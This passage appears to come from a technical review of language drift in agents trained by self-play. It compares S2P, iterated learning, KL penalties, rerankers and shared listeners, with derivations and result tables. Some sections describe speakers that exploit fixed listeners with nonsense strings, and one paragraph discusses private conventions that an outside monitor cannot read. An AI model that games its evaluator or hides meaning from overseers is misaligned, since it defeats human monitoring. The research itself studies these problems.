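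The team compared S2P with their own method, seeded iterated learning, which uses no human data after the first stage. Each cycle starts by copying the current speaker, the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trains on the task with a listener for 4,000 steps, during which it may drift. It then translates French sentences, choosing the most probable word at each step, and the student imitates these translations for only 200 steps. Finally, the listener spends 300 steps adapting to the student. The method borrows from a theory of how human languages keep their structure as each generation learns from the one before. Because the student imitates the teacher only briefly, it tends to pick up regular patterns and miss oddities.

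The scores below are averages over five runs for the methods that train by self-play. Fluency is again negative log-likelihood under a language model, and image retrieval is accuracy with 20 photographs.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Fluency (lower is better) | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 29.39 | 15.68 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Plain self-play | 14.50 | 27.11 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
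| S2P, λ = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| S2P, λ = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| S2P, λ = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 2.15 | 21.7% |
| S2P and iterated learning combined | Highest at the end of training | Similar to either method alone | Better than either method alone | – |

The last row comes from *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, which presents its results as curves. In their discussion, Lu and colleagues say the English score fell by 10.2 points under plain self-play, but the scores they list imply a fall of 14.9, possibly because the two figures come from different stages of training.

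With a weight of 0.1, S2P prevented only 31% of the English loss. A weight of 1 prevented all of it, and the German score was still within a point of the best. Increasing the weight to 5 raised the English score by another 1.1 points but lowered the German score by 2.7. S2P works well in this game with the right weight, but finding it takes some experimentation.

With a weight of 1, S2P left the English slightly less fluent than before self-play but easier to match to the right photograph. Iterated learning made the English more fluent but barely changed how easy it was to match. These results are consistent with how the methods work, since S2P keeps training the speaker on human English paired with particular French sentences, whereas iterated learning trains it only on the teacher model's translations. Imitating those translations can make the English more regular, but it adds no human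 evidence about what the words mean.

The 22 people who compared translations gave similar results, though many of the differences could be due to chance. When they could see the French, they preferred S2P to plain self-play in 84% of comparisons, and iterated learning to plain self-play in 88%. They also preferred each method to the speaker from before self-play in 60% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. But when they saw only the English, they preferred the earlier speaker to S2P in 69% of comparisons. Human translations beat both methods by a wide margin in both tests.

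Some otherwise good sentences still had errors of meaning. For a caption about a woman playing her violin, the pretrained speaker had correctly written "her", but both S2P and iterated learning produced "a woman playing a piece on his violin".

Iterated learning also has to continue for as long as the agents train on the task. When Lu and colleagues stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and switched to plain self-play, the English score immediately began to fall. This matches the finding in the image game that starting with good language does not by itself prevent it from deteriorating. *An Empirical Study on the Generalization Power of Neural Representations* (2021) describes a similar cycle for a visual guessing game, in which a questioner plays, turns its dialogues into new training data and learns from them.

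### The late collapse of supervised self-play

The table gives each run's scores at the point where its German was best, so it can't show what happens if training continues. In the artificial-language game, where the agents had only ten labelled objects, Lu and colleagues had already seen S2P's language score become unstable towards the end of training, and they suspected overfitting to the small dataset.

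*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, by the same team, reports a more serious problem in the translation game. S2P's English score held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed, and the collapse was reproducible. Raising λ could delay the collapse, but a large enough increase substantially lowered the German score.

To find the cause, the team compared the gradients of the two losses, which are the directions in which each loss pushes the speaker's parameters. They measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The cosine stayed around zero early in training and began to turn negative just when the English score collapsed. In the team's view, the supervised loss pulls the speaker towards the language of talks, the game pulls it towards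 the language of captions, and this conflict eventually destabilises training.

This is plausible, but the timing doesn't establish whether the conflict or the drift came first. Drift could also cause the conflict, because once the speaker's English has drifted, reducing the supervised loss requires larger corrections, and these work against the task loss. Supervising the speaker on captions instead of talks would have tested this more directly.

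Iterated learning did not collapse, but its speaker gave human translations of the captions a much lower probability than the S2P speaker did. The team attributes this to the lack of human data after the first stage, but the way the teacher chooses its translations probably contributes too. Always giving the best translation favours common words, as the language-model reward does, so a student that imitates the teacher will learn to assign low probability to less common alternatives. The poorer fit to human text may therefore reflect a loss of variety more than a change in what words mean.

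The combined method adds the supervised loss to the teacher's training, while the student still learns only by imitation. It avoided the late collapse and ended with the highest English score of the methods tested. It fit human translations better than iterated learning did, but not as well as S2P. A run of 200,000 steps took 24 hours, the same as S2P, compared with 18 for iterated learning and 17 for plain self-play. Mixing human examples into the data that the student imitates was less stable, depended heavily on the proportions and never did as well.

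Resetting the model is another way to undo drift. Lu and colleagues found that returning to the pretrained model in every cycle soon stopped the task score from improving. Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, returns more gradually. It keeps a running average of the model's parameters during training, and at intervals it replaces the model with this average, then replaces the average with the starting model. The agent recovers quickly after each reset. In the translation game, the method achieved the best results up to that time, with higher reward and less drift over the same number of steps. Like iterated learning, it adds no human examples during self-play, so it can preserve the starting model's knowledge of English but can't correct that model's mistakes.

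### What a weighted supervised loss guarantees

None of these papers derives a limit on drift from the weighted loss, but a short calculation gives one. Let J(π) be the average reward that a speaker π earns, with every reward between 0 and 1. Let C(π) be its cross-entropy on the human data, in nats per message. Training with a supervised term of weight λ tries to maximise

J(π) − λ · C(π).

Write π₀ for the starting model and π* for the best speaker by this measure. Since π* does at least as well as π₀,

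J(π*) − λ · C(π*) ≥ J(π₀) − λ · C(π₀).

Rearranging gives

C(π*) − C(π₀) ≤ (J(π*) − J(π₀)) / λ ≤ 1/λ.

The best speaker's cross-entropy on human data can therefore exceed the starting model's by at most 1/λ. With λ = 1, the limit is 1 nat per message. If the starting model already earns a reward of 0.8, only 0.2 is left to gain, so the limit is 0.2/λ. Training doesn't have to find the best speaker, because the same limits apply to any speaker that does at least as well as the starting model on the combined measure. These numbers don't apply directly to the weights in the translation game, where the task loss is a cross-entropy and can be greater than 1.

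Cross-entropy can rise only slightly even when a speaker drifts a lot. Suppose a speaker that matches people exactly starts sending a random half of its messages in a private code that people never use. Each human sentence becomes half as likely, so the cross-entropy rises by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per message. For a 12-word message, that is about 0.06 nats per word, although a person could not understand half of what the speaker sends. Self-play in the negotiation study raised cross-entropy by about 0.07 nats per word.

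Whether training would favour such a speaker depends on how much the private code helps with the task. Let g be the extra reward that a private message earns over a human one, and q the share of private messages. The speaker gains q · g in reward and pays −λ ln(1 − q) in the supervised term. The best share is then

q = 1 − λ/g,

or zero if λ is at least g. Suppose human sentences succeed 60% of the time and private messages always succeed, so that g = 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the best speaker would use the private code for 75% of its messages, and with λ = 0.2 for half of them. Only at λ = 0.4 or above would it stay with human sentences entirely. The supervised term prevents the speaker from giving up human sentences altogether, because its cost grows without limit as q approaches 1, but it puts no direct price on sending anything else.

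The guarantee is even weaker if the human data come from different situations than the game. A speaker in the translation game could, in principle, write ordinary English for talks and a private code for captions without increasing its cross-entropy on the talks. A clean split is hard to learn because one network handles both kinds of text, but S2P's late collapse is consistent with a partial split.

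Supervising the listener as well closes part of the gap. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* specifies that the listener in the translation game kept training on human English-German sentence pairs. A speaker that swapped the meanings of two English words would conflict with that training and would probably receive less reward. Strings that people never write do not occur in the human data, so the listener can learn any meaning for them without contradicting that data. Supervising both agents should therefore protect the meanings of existing words better than it prevents new strings, though a human reader would at least notice the new strings.

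A KL penalty that compares the agent's messages with the starting model makes private messages costly directly. According to Liao and colleagues, researchers often use such penalties in language games. Suppose the starting model matches people and gives one particular private message a probability of one in a trillion, as it would for 12 words with a one-in-ten chance each. If the coin-tossing speaker sends this message on every tails, the divergence is

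½ ln(½) + ½ ln(½ / 10⁻¹²),

or about 13.1 nats. The same behaviour raised the supervised loss by only 0.69.

The penalty also limits how far each message's probability can rise. If β is the weight on the penalty and r is a message's reward, the best speaker multiplies the message's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) use this formula to vary the strength of the penalty in large language models without retraining them. With rewards between 0 and 1, a message's probability can grow by a factor of at most e^(1/β). For β = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000, so the private message would still appear at most once in 45 million messages. Without the penalty, the best speaker would send only the messages with the highest reward, however improbable they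 were at the start.

A KL penalty can protect meaning only if the comparison model takes the situation into account. The KL penalty that did badly for Lu and colleagues compared the speaker with a language model of English captions that was not given the French. It could penalise odd English but not a fluent mistranslation, so its failure is not evidence against comparing the speaker with an earlier version of itself given the same French sentence.

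Even such a comparison permits some pragmatic drift. Suppose the starting model describes either of two red cups as "the red cup" half the time and "the cup that is red" half the time. A speaker that learns to reserve one phrase for each cup has a KL divergence from the starting model of only ln 2, the same small amount that the coin-tossing speaker added to the supervised loss. If the human data contained both phrases for both cups, the supervised loss would penalise this change heavily, because the speaker would no longer use one of the phrases that people use for each cup.

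## Captioning and a reference game trained together, tested on human listeners

In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues compared ten speakers in a game about pictures, with people as the listeners. Two of the speakers were trained on a multitask objective, a form of S2P that combines captioning with the game. Neither Lowe and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues asked people to act on a message when they compared training schedules.

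### The game and its two listeners

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a set of about 10,000 clip-art scenes with roughly six human captions each. Many captions mention two characters, Mike and Jenny. In each round, both players see two scenes. The speaker knows which is the target and describes it. The listener then picks a scene, and both earn 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The team prepared 1,000 easy test pairs and 1,000 difficult ones, in which the scenes are more alike. The figures below are for difficult pairs.

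To test how well captions written for a single scene work in this game, the team had human speakers send existing captions to human listeners, for 50 rounds per condition. Speakers who could not see the other scene sent a caption at random and succeeded 81% of the time. Speakers who saw both scenes could choose a suitable caption, and they succeeded 97% of the time. Existing captions are therefore nearly always enough if the speaker picks the right one.

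Every speaker first trained with a joint listener, except those that learned only from captions. The team also trained a fixed listener on messages from a simple program. For each target, the program sent the human caption that shared the fewest words with the other scene's captions, so the fixed listener learned to interpret only sentences that people had written. People took part in the tests but supplied no rewards during training.

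### How the speakers learned

One speaker trained only on the game, with 100 symbols and no human data. The captioner learned only to reproduce human captions of the target. It generated sentences in two ways, by taking the most probable word at each step (greedy) or by drawing 20 sentences and keeping the most probable one.

Reward fine-tuning starts from the trained captioner and applies REINFORCE, with or without a KL penalty. The multitask speaker minimises both losses together:

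L = − r · Σ log p(m_i | earlier words, image) − λ · Σ log p(c_i | earlier words, image).

Here m is the message the speaker sent, r is the reward it earned, c is a human caption of the target, and λ is 0.1 or 1.

The fine-tuned speaker never sees the other scene, because the captioner takes only one image as input. The multitask speaker builds on the same kind of captioner, so it apparently doesn't see the other scene either. These speakers can learn which details tend to distinguish scenes, but they can't tell which detail distinguishes the two scenes in a given round.

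Rerankers get round this by separating writing from choosing. The captioner stays frozen and supplies 20 candidate sentences about the target. The speaker then learns from reward which candidate to send, taking both scenes into account. The noisy-channel reranker chooses a sentence s with probability

π(s) ∝ q(target | s, both scenes) · p(s | target),

where p is the captioner's probability and q is the speaker's own estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading s. Suppose the captioner gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.3 and "Jenny has a ball" 0.2. Both scenes show Mike in a hat, but only the target shows Jenny with a ball, so q is 0.5 for the first sentence and 0.9 for the second. The products are 0.15 and 0.18, and the speaker now favours the more useful sentence.

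The second reranker, called a product of experts, replaces q with a general score for each sentence and raises p to the power 0 or 1. It merges the two scenes into one vector and compares that vector with the sentence, so its design does not require a high-scoring sentence to fit the target better than the other scene.

### Success with agents and with people

The table shows how often each speaker's listener picked the right scene. Chance is 50%. The last four rows use human captions of the target instead of generated sentences.

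| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | Human listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 98% | – | 50% |
| Captioner, best of 20 samples | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Captioner, greedy | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Reward fine-tuning | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Reward fine-tuning with KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Multitask, λ = 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Multitask, λ = 1 | 90% | 69% | 69% |
| Product-of-experts reranker, power 0 | 92% | 81% | 81% |
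| Product-of-experts reranker, power 1 | 91% | 83% | 78% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| Human caption, random | 74% | 72% | 81% |
| Human caption, fewest shared words | 73% | 82% | 87% |
| Human captions, product of experts | 88% | 85% | 93% |
| Human captions, noisy channel | 78% | 83% | 88% |

The multitask speaker with a caption weight of 0.1 beat the greedy captioner by 17 points when playing with its own partner, but did 7 points worse than the captioner with people, even though the captioner had never played the game. Raising the caption weight to 1 did not help. A weight of 1 had prevented all the measured loss of English in the translation game, but the two studies scale their training losses differently, so the weights are not equivalent.

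The multitask speaker succeeded with the joint listener 94% of the time, which is suspiciously high for a speaker that apparently cannot see the alternatives it has to rule out. With random human captions, sent under the same limitation, a joint listener succeeded only 74% of the time. The multitask speaker's messages, such as "mike is jenny on the the tent", must have told the listener more about the target than ordinary captions do, and people could not understand the extra information.

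#### Which differences are secure

Each human score has a standard error of about two points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about three. The team collected the judgements in three sessions, which further complicates comparisons. The first session covered the captioners and the rerankers that used generated sentences, the second covered the multitask and fine-tuned speakers, and the third covered the speakers that used human captions.

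The noisy-channel reranker's 8-point lead over the greedy captioner is reliable, since it is about three standard errors and was measured within a single session, but the product of experts' lead of at most 3 points is not. In the second session, the multitask speaker with λ = 0.1 beat fine-tuning without a penalty by 2.7 standard errors, but the results show no clear difference between the two multitask weights.

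Multitask training and captioning were compared across different sessions. The multitask speakers scored 7 and 9 points lower, or 2.3 and 2.9 standard errors, which would be fairly convincing if both methods had been tested in the same session. But people in the second session also read the fine-tuned speaker's garbled messages, which may have made them less careful. Fatigue cannot explain the fixed listener's results, which were also worse with the multitask speakers (71% and 69%) than with the captioners (73% and 77%). We can therefore be confident that training the speaker on the game brought people no visible benefit. It also likely made the speaker harder to understand, though this is less certain.

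### Automatic measures of drift

The team measured each message's log-probability under a language model and under a captioning model that sees the target. They also counted how many of the message's words and three-word sequences appeared in the human captions. Higher values mean less drift on every measure. The third column of the table subtracts the language model's log-probability from the captioning model's, to show how much more probable the message becomes once the model sees the target.

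| Speaker | Language model | Captioning model | Gain from the image | Words in captions | Three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, best of 20 | −8.71 | −7.77 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Captioner, greedy | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Reward fine-tuning | −442.00 | −279.55 | 162.45 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Multitask, λ = 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | −1.59 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
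| Multitask, λ = 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Product of experts, power 0 | −10.18 | −8.79 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Product of experts, power 1 | −8.95 | −7.94 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 1.43 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

Structural drift is easy to see in strings such as "it is camping camping", which fine-tuning produced without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty fixed most of these errors.

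Lazaridou and colleagues conclude that all their regularisers, including the heavier caption weight, limited both structural and semantic drift. The two log-probabilities support this, but word overlap does not, since the share of words that appeared in human captions fell from 0.78 to 0.63 when the caption weight rose from 0.1 to 1.

The subtraction removes some of the effect of fluency on the captioning model's score. The gain is almost zero for the heavily weighted multitask speaker, so its messages had become fairly good English but were hardly more probable for the target than in general. The gain is negative for the lightly weighted speaker, and larger for the rerankers than for the captioner. This calculation is rough because it compares two separate models, and it is unreliable for gibberish, as the figure of 162 shows. It also doesn't explain why people did worse with the penalised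 fine-tuned speaker than with the captioner.

#### Which measures predicted human success

For each of these nine speakers, the team divided the messages by whether people had understood them correctly and tested whether the two groups differed on each measure. Word overlap predicted human success for six speakers, overlap of three-word sequences for five, and the language model's score for three. The captioning model's score, which was meant to capture meaning without human references, predicted success for none. No measure predicted success for the noisy-channel reranker, which people understood best.

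This is not very surprising, because none of the measures takes the other scene into account. The captioning model's score is more useful for comparing training methods. The four speakers whose captioning weights were changed by reward all scored below −10, and people succeeded with them at most 71% of the time. The other five scored above −9, and people succeeded with them at least 77% of the time.

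The fixed listener takes both scenes into account, and the team found that its success significantly predicted human listeners' success. Across the thirteen speakers with all three scores, the correlation with human success is 0.84 for the fixed listener and −0.19 for the joint listener. A listener trained in advance on human sentences is therefore a reasonable substitute for people in tests, at least for speakers that have not trained against it.

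### Private meanings for true sentences

To look for pragmatic drift without the other two kinds, Lazaridou and colleagues built a version in which the speaker could send only human captions of the target. Its sentences were therefore fluent and true, and only the product-of-experts reranker's choice among them could change.

They then let reward change more of the system. At first, only the reranker and the ordinary joint listener learned. Next, the speaker's image-recognition network learned too, and finally the listener's.

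| What learned from the game | Joint listener | Human listener | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Reranker and both image networks | 96% | 88% | +8 |

In one test round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess, but the joint listener chose correctly. The team suggests that the two agents had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat, or even a difference in pixel brightness.

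The experiment is the most direct evidence of pragmatic drift in this line of work, but it is not conclusive. The joint listener's 8-point rise is far outside chance variation on 1,000 pairs. The human score fell by 4 points, which is about 1.9 standard errors if each speaker again received 400 judgements, and the team does not report how much results vary between training runs. Most of the gap between the machine and human scores thus comes from the machine's improvement. Some or all of that improvement may not be drift, because a listener whose image network adapts to clip art may recognise the scenes better. That would not explain why people did worse, however, so the case for drift depends heavily on the human decline, which is the less certain result.

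The hat example has a similar weakness, since a listener choosing between two options would be right half the time by chance. A stronger test would be to collect many captions that are equally true of both scenes and check whether the joint listener still chose correctly more than 50% of the time.

Private meanings can also be detected by replacing the trained partner with an outside reader. Denamganaï (2026) did this in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* with two pairs of language models. In each pair, one model explains a third model's internal activity in English, and the other reconstructs that activity from the explanation. The relabelling argument applies to the reconstruction score too. An outside reader extracted as much from one pair's explanations as the trained partner did, but the other pair's trained partner did better than the outside reader on some tests,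 which suggests private conventions. Neither pair's explanations helped much in telling true accounts from similar false ones, so private conventions were not the main problem.

People form private conventions all the time, and these are not always harmful. Lazaridou and colleagues compare the agents' habit to the "conceptual pacts" that two people make in conversation. The agents' pacts cause trouble because the human listener was not there when they were made. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained speakers to form conventions with the listener during a game. Each picture comes up several times, and the listener learns after every guess which picture was meant. Training favoured the shortest description that a simulated listener understood. In games about photographs, messages to human listeners shrank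 by 41% from beginning to end, while success rose by about 15%. The listeners could follow the shorter messages because they had seen the longer ones.

### Rewards from a listener that cannot change

A fixed listener would solve the problem if co-adaptation were its only cause. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers with rewards from the fixed listener. The table compares success after training with the joint listener to success after training with the fixed one.

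| Speaker | Tested on fixed listener | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 77% → 81% | 69% → 75% |
| Multitask, λ = 0.1 | 71% → 80% | 71% → 68% |
| Product of experts, power 0 | 81% → 93% | 81% → 86% |
| Noisy channel | 84% → 88% | 86% → 87% |

People did somewhat better with two of the speakers, by about 1.9 standard errors each, but no better with the multitask speaker, even though that speaker's success with the fixed listener rose by 9 points. Since the listener had not changed, the speaker must have learned messages that worked on this network but not on people. The fixed listener is also a less reliable stand-in for people once a speaker has trained against it. It succeeded with the retrained product-of-experts speaker 93% of the time, compared with 86% for people.

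*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) showed how a speaker can exploit a fixed listener. Its speakers described one of three simple shapes and learned only from the listener's response, without a loss on human captions. With a vocabulary of 15 tokens, a speaker reached 90% accuracy in new games with its training listener and 80% with an unfamiliar one. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, it reached 94% with its training listener but only 36% with an unfamiliar one, where chance is 33%. Only 1% of its tokens were among those used to describe the shapes.

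The listener had learned to interpret phrases like "blue circle", but it was just as confident about strings it had never seen. The speaker could easily find some, among the many possible strings, that happened to produce the right answer. Wang and colleagues countered this by averaging the predictions of up to 30 listeners trained on different data. If three listeners are each certain that a nonsense string means a different shape, and one of them picks the target, the target's average probability is one third and the speaker's loss is ln 3, or about 1.1. A phrase that all three interpret correctly has a loss close to zero. With 30 listeners, the speaker did nearly as well with new listeners as with familiar ones, though still only 48% of its tokens came from the shape vocabulary. No people took part in the experiment.

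Training with varied partners also helped speakers communicate with people. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* reports 1,000 games with human listeners. No one played consecutive games with the same agent, so people had little chance to learn its habits. Speakers trained with a changing population came closer to the success of two humans playing together than speakers trained with S2P or iterated learning did.

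#### Later success with reward fine-tuning

In the 2020 experiment, reward fine-tuning made a captioner harder for people to understand. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*. Without using human captions, they fine-tuned a captioner with REINFORCE so that CLIP, a frozen model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, could pick out the right photograph from 100. People then tried to find a photograph among ten similar ones. They succeeded 36.2% of the time with captions from before fine-tuning, 47.6% with captions from after it, and 42.8% with the text that accompanied the photographs on the web.

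The gain over the original captioner is large. The lead over the web text is less certain than the paper suggests, because it is only about 1.5 standard errors if each figure comes from 500 judgements. On photographs from the same source, BLEU fell from 7.3 to 3.9 although people understood the captions better. The web texts were often vague or depended on the page around them, and fine-tuning moved the captions towards colours and visible objects, so in this case it helped to move away from the human sentences in the training data.

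*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* reports a similar result. Its main speakers learned from a model of where people look, but it also trained a comparison speaker only on whether a frozen vision-language model could locate the object described, with a KL penalty. After this training, people's success at locating the object rose from 75.2% to 86.0%, compared with 92.5% for descriptions written by people. The speaker's messages grew from 15.4 words to 18.1, while people used 3.4.

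Another speaker, rewarded for each word that brought the frozen model's guess closer to the object, cut its messages to an average of 4.4 words. It did well with a machine listener that was not the model used in training, but people succeeded only 73.9% of the time. Success with an unfamiliar model therefore does not guarantee that people will understand.

These experiments differ from the 2020 one in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the quality of the listener is a plausible one. The fixed listener of Lazaridou and colleagues had learned from about 8,000 clip-art scenes, so it probably had many more errors for a speaker to exploit than a listener trained on hundreds of millions of pictures.

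### Why rerankers drift less, and where they stop working

A reranker can send only sentences that its captioner proposes. If the captioner generates a sentence with probability p, the chance that the sentence appears among 20 samples is at most 20p, so the reranker can send it at most 20 times as often as the captioner generates it. This limit holds for any reward, so private strings stay rare, which a supervised term alone does not ensure.

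As with a KL penalty, the limit is weaker for meaning, because a reranker can reserve one of two equally common phrases for one kind of scene just by doubling its probability there. A reranker can also favour the captioner's mistakes. The product of experts once described a tent on the ground as "the tent is in the tree", and the team saw it use "tree" for the ground more than once. The frozen captioner must have proposed the sentence, but training on the reward led the speaker to choose it.

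The idea of choosing among a captioner's sentences is older than its use in self-play. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, used the same clip-art scenes. They trained a captioner and a listener separately on human captions, drew 100 sentences from the captioner, and sent the one with the highest value of

p_captioner(s)^λ · p_listener(target | s)^(1−λ).

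People's success rose from 64% to 81% overall, and from 53% to 68% on pairs that differed by a single object. The two agents never adapted to each other. The test pairs differ from those used in 2020, so the gains are not directly comparable, but reranking evidently helps a great deal even without self-play.

Andreas and Klein also warned that a speaker which optimises a fixed, learned listener's judgement might find sentences that produce the right response but no longer resemble human language, so they included the captioner's probability. With no weight on that probability (λ = 0), the sentences were less fluent. A weight of only 0.02 raised their fluency rating to 4.8 out of 5, the same as the captioner's.

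The dependence on candidates is also the main weakness, because reward affects the choice among sentences but not which sentences the captioner generates. Lazaridou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and expect poor results from a more general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples may have little to do with the situation. If one sentence in ten would work, 20 samples include at least one that works 88% of the time. The figure drops to 18% if one in a hundred would work, and to 2% if one in a thousand would.

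Drawing more samples helps but takes more computation. In the 2016 experiment, people succeeded 66% of the time when the speaker drew one sentence, 75% with ten, 83% with a hundred and 85% with a thousand. Andreas and Klein tried to avoid the extra computation by training a speaker that sees both scenes to imitate the reranker's choices. It reached only 69%, not significantly better than the plain captioner. This makes it doubtful that the multitask speaker would have matched the rerankers if the 2020 team had shown it the second scene.

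## One listener shared across several tasks

Freezing a listener stops it from learning a private code, but it also stops it from improving, and a speaker can still exploit its mistakes. Jacob and colleagues let the listener keep learning but share it among several speakers at once, each with its own task. They took the idea from human languages, where words survive better if many people use them often. Their objective uses no human data after the first stage, unlike the one that added captioning to a reference game.

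They prove that a second task prevents semantic drift in a very small game and report that extra tasks reduce it in a complex one. The proof is correct, but the protection depends on how the speakers start, and a different task does not always provide it.

### How a single pair reverses its words

The small game is the one from the relabelling argument, where red is the right button for a triangle and blue for a square. Let θI be the probability that the speaker names the right button, and θE the probability that the listener presses the button named. (The letters stand for "instructor" and "executor", the paper's terms for speaker and listener.) The expected reward is again

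J = θI·θE + (1 − θI)(1 − θE).

Its slope with respect to θI is 2θE − 1, and its slope with respect to θE is 2θI − 1. Jacob and colleagues use half this reward, which changes only the speed of learning. If training moves each parameter up its slope in very small steps, then

dθI/dt = θE − ½ and dθE/dt = θI − ½.

Each agent thus moves towards English if its partner follows English more than half the time, and away from it otherwise.

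Adding the two equations shows that θI + θE − 1 grows as e^t and never changes sign. Subtracting them shows that the difference between the agents shrinks as e^(−t), so the agents come to agree. If the sum of their starting values is above 1, both parameters reach 1 and the words keep their meanings. If it is below 1, both reach 0 and the meanings are reversed.

Suppose the speaker starts at θI = 0.2 and the listener at θE = 0.7. The listener is on the human side, but the sum is only 0.9. The solution for the listener is

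θE − ½ = −0.05e^t + 0.25e^(−t).

This falls below zero when e^(2t) = 5, at t of about 0.8. By then the speaker has improved slightly, to 0.28, but the listener has lost its reading of the words faster than the speaker has learned to name the right button. Both parameters reach 0 by about t = 2.4, and the pair earns full reward with the words' meanings reversed.

A good listener is therefore not enough, because if both starting values are drawn at random, a quarter of the pairs whose listener starts above ½ will still reverse their words. The listener's incentive is also the same whether the speaker has poor English or poor judgement. A speaker that says "push blue" in response to a triangle may have used the wrong word or given bad advice, and in both cases the listener earns more by doing the opposite.

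### Adding the mirrored task

Now add a task with the rewards exchanged, so that blue is right for the triangle and red for the square. A second speaker plays this task with the same listener. Its parameter, θI2, is still the probability of sending "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square, although these are now the wrong buttons. Averaged over both tasks, the equations become

dθI1/dt = ½(θE − ½),

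dθI2/dt = −½(θE − ½),

dθE/dt = ½(θI1 − θI2).

Jacob and colleagues assume that the two speakers start with the same parameter. The listener then feels no push at first, because θI1 − θI2 is zero. If it starts above ½, the speakers begin to move apart, each towards the right message for its own task, and this pushes the listener further up. With the same starting values as before, 0.2 for each speaker and 0.7 for the listener,

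θE − ½ = 0.2·cosh(t/√2).

The function cosh(z), the average of e^z and e^(−z), starts at 1 and only grows. The formula holds until about t = 1.6, when the second speaker's parameter reaches its limit of 0 and the listener is at 0.85. The listener then rises to 1 at about t = 2.3. The speakers' starting value does not appear in the formula, so under these assumptions any listener that starts above ½ keeps the human meanings.

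A listener that starts below ½ moves away from English just as reliably, so the first stage of training still has to supply the human meanings.

### What the protection depends on

The speakers' equal start matters because it makes their mistakes cancel out. A speaker that sends "push red" for the triangle 20% of the time names the right button in 20% of rounds in the original task, but in 80% of rounds in the mirrored one. With two identical speakers, the error rate in one task therefore equals the success rate in the other.

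To separate this effect from the effect of having a different task, describe each speaker by how often it names the right button. In these terms the equations are the same whether the second task is mirrored or merely a copy of the first. The listener keeps its meanings if

(the two speakers' starting probabilities of naming the right button, added together) − 1 + √2·(θE − ½)

is greater than zero, and reverses them if it is less. The table applies this to a listener that starts at 0.7.

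| Tasks | Chance that each speaker starts by naming the right button | What happens to the words |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 0.2 | Reversed at t ≈ 0.80 |
| Same task twice, identical speakers | 0.2 and 0.2 | Reversed at t ≈ 0.72 |
| Same task twice, different speakers | 0.2 and 0.8 | Kept |
| Mirrored task, identical speakers | 0.2 and 0.8 | Kept |
| Mirrored task, speakers slightly apart | 0.2 and 0.6 | Kept |
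| Mirrored task, speakers further apart | 0.2 and 0.4 | Reversed at t ≈ 1.25 |

Adding a duplicate task with an identical speaker gives no protection and is slightly harmful. The listener learns from both speakers' messages, while each speaker learns only from its own, so the listener adapts to the speakers' mistakes faster than they can correct them. Among pairs with random starting values and a good listener, the share that reverse their words rises from 25% to 32%.

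In the last two rows, the guarantee holds when the speakers differ slightly but not when they differ a lot. If the two speakers start at unrelated random values, a second task lowers the share of reversals only from 25% to 23%, and a copy of the first task works as well as a mirrored one. A different task helps because the same habit that is a mistake in one task gives good advice in the other. This is useful when developers start all the speakers as copies of one model, as Jacob and colleagues do in their larger experiment.

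Exactly opposed rewards are another strong assumption, but the two tasks do not need equal training time. In the worked case, with identical speakers, the words keep their meanings as long as the mirrored task makes up more than about 23% of training. A larger vocabulary requires more tasks. With ten objects and ten buttons, the habits of identical speakers cancel out fully only if every object is paired with every button equally often across the tasks, which requires at least ten tasks.

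Jacob and colleagues point out that giving each agent a single parameter builds in the assumption that different messages lead to different actions. A neural network can instead come to treat two messages alike, or change the meaning of one word without changing the others.

The listener must also be unable to tell which task it is playing. Otherwise it may learn a separate meaning for each word in each task, and the two tasks become independent games. In the worked case, the listener would then reverse the meanings of its words in the original task and keep them in the mirrored one. A network that observes the situation as well as the message may well learn to tell the tasks apart.

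### Several versions of a strategy game

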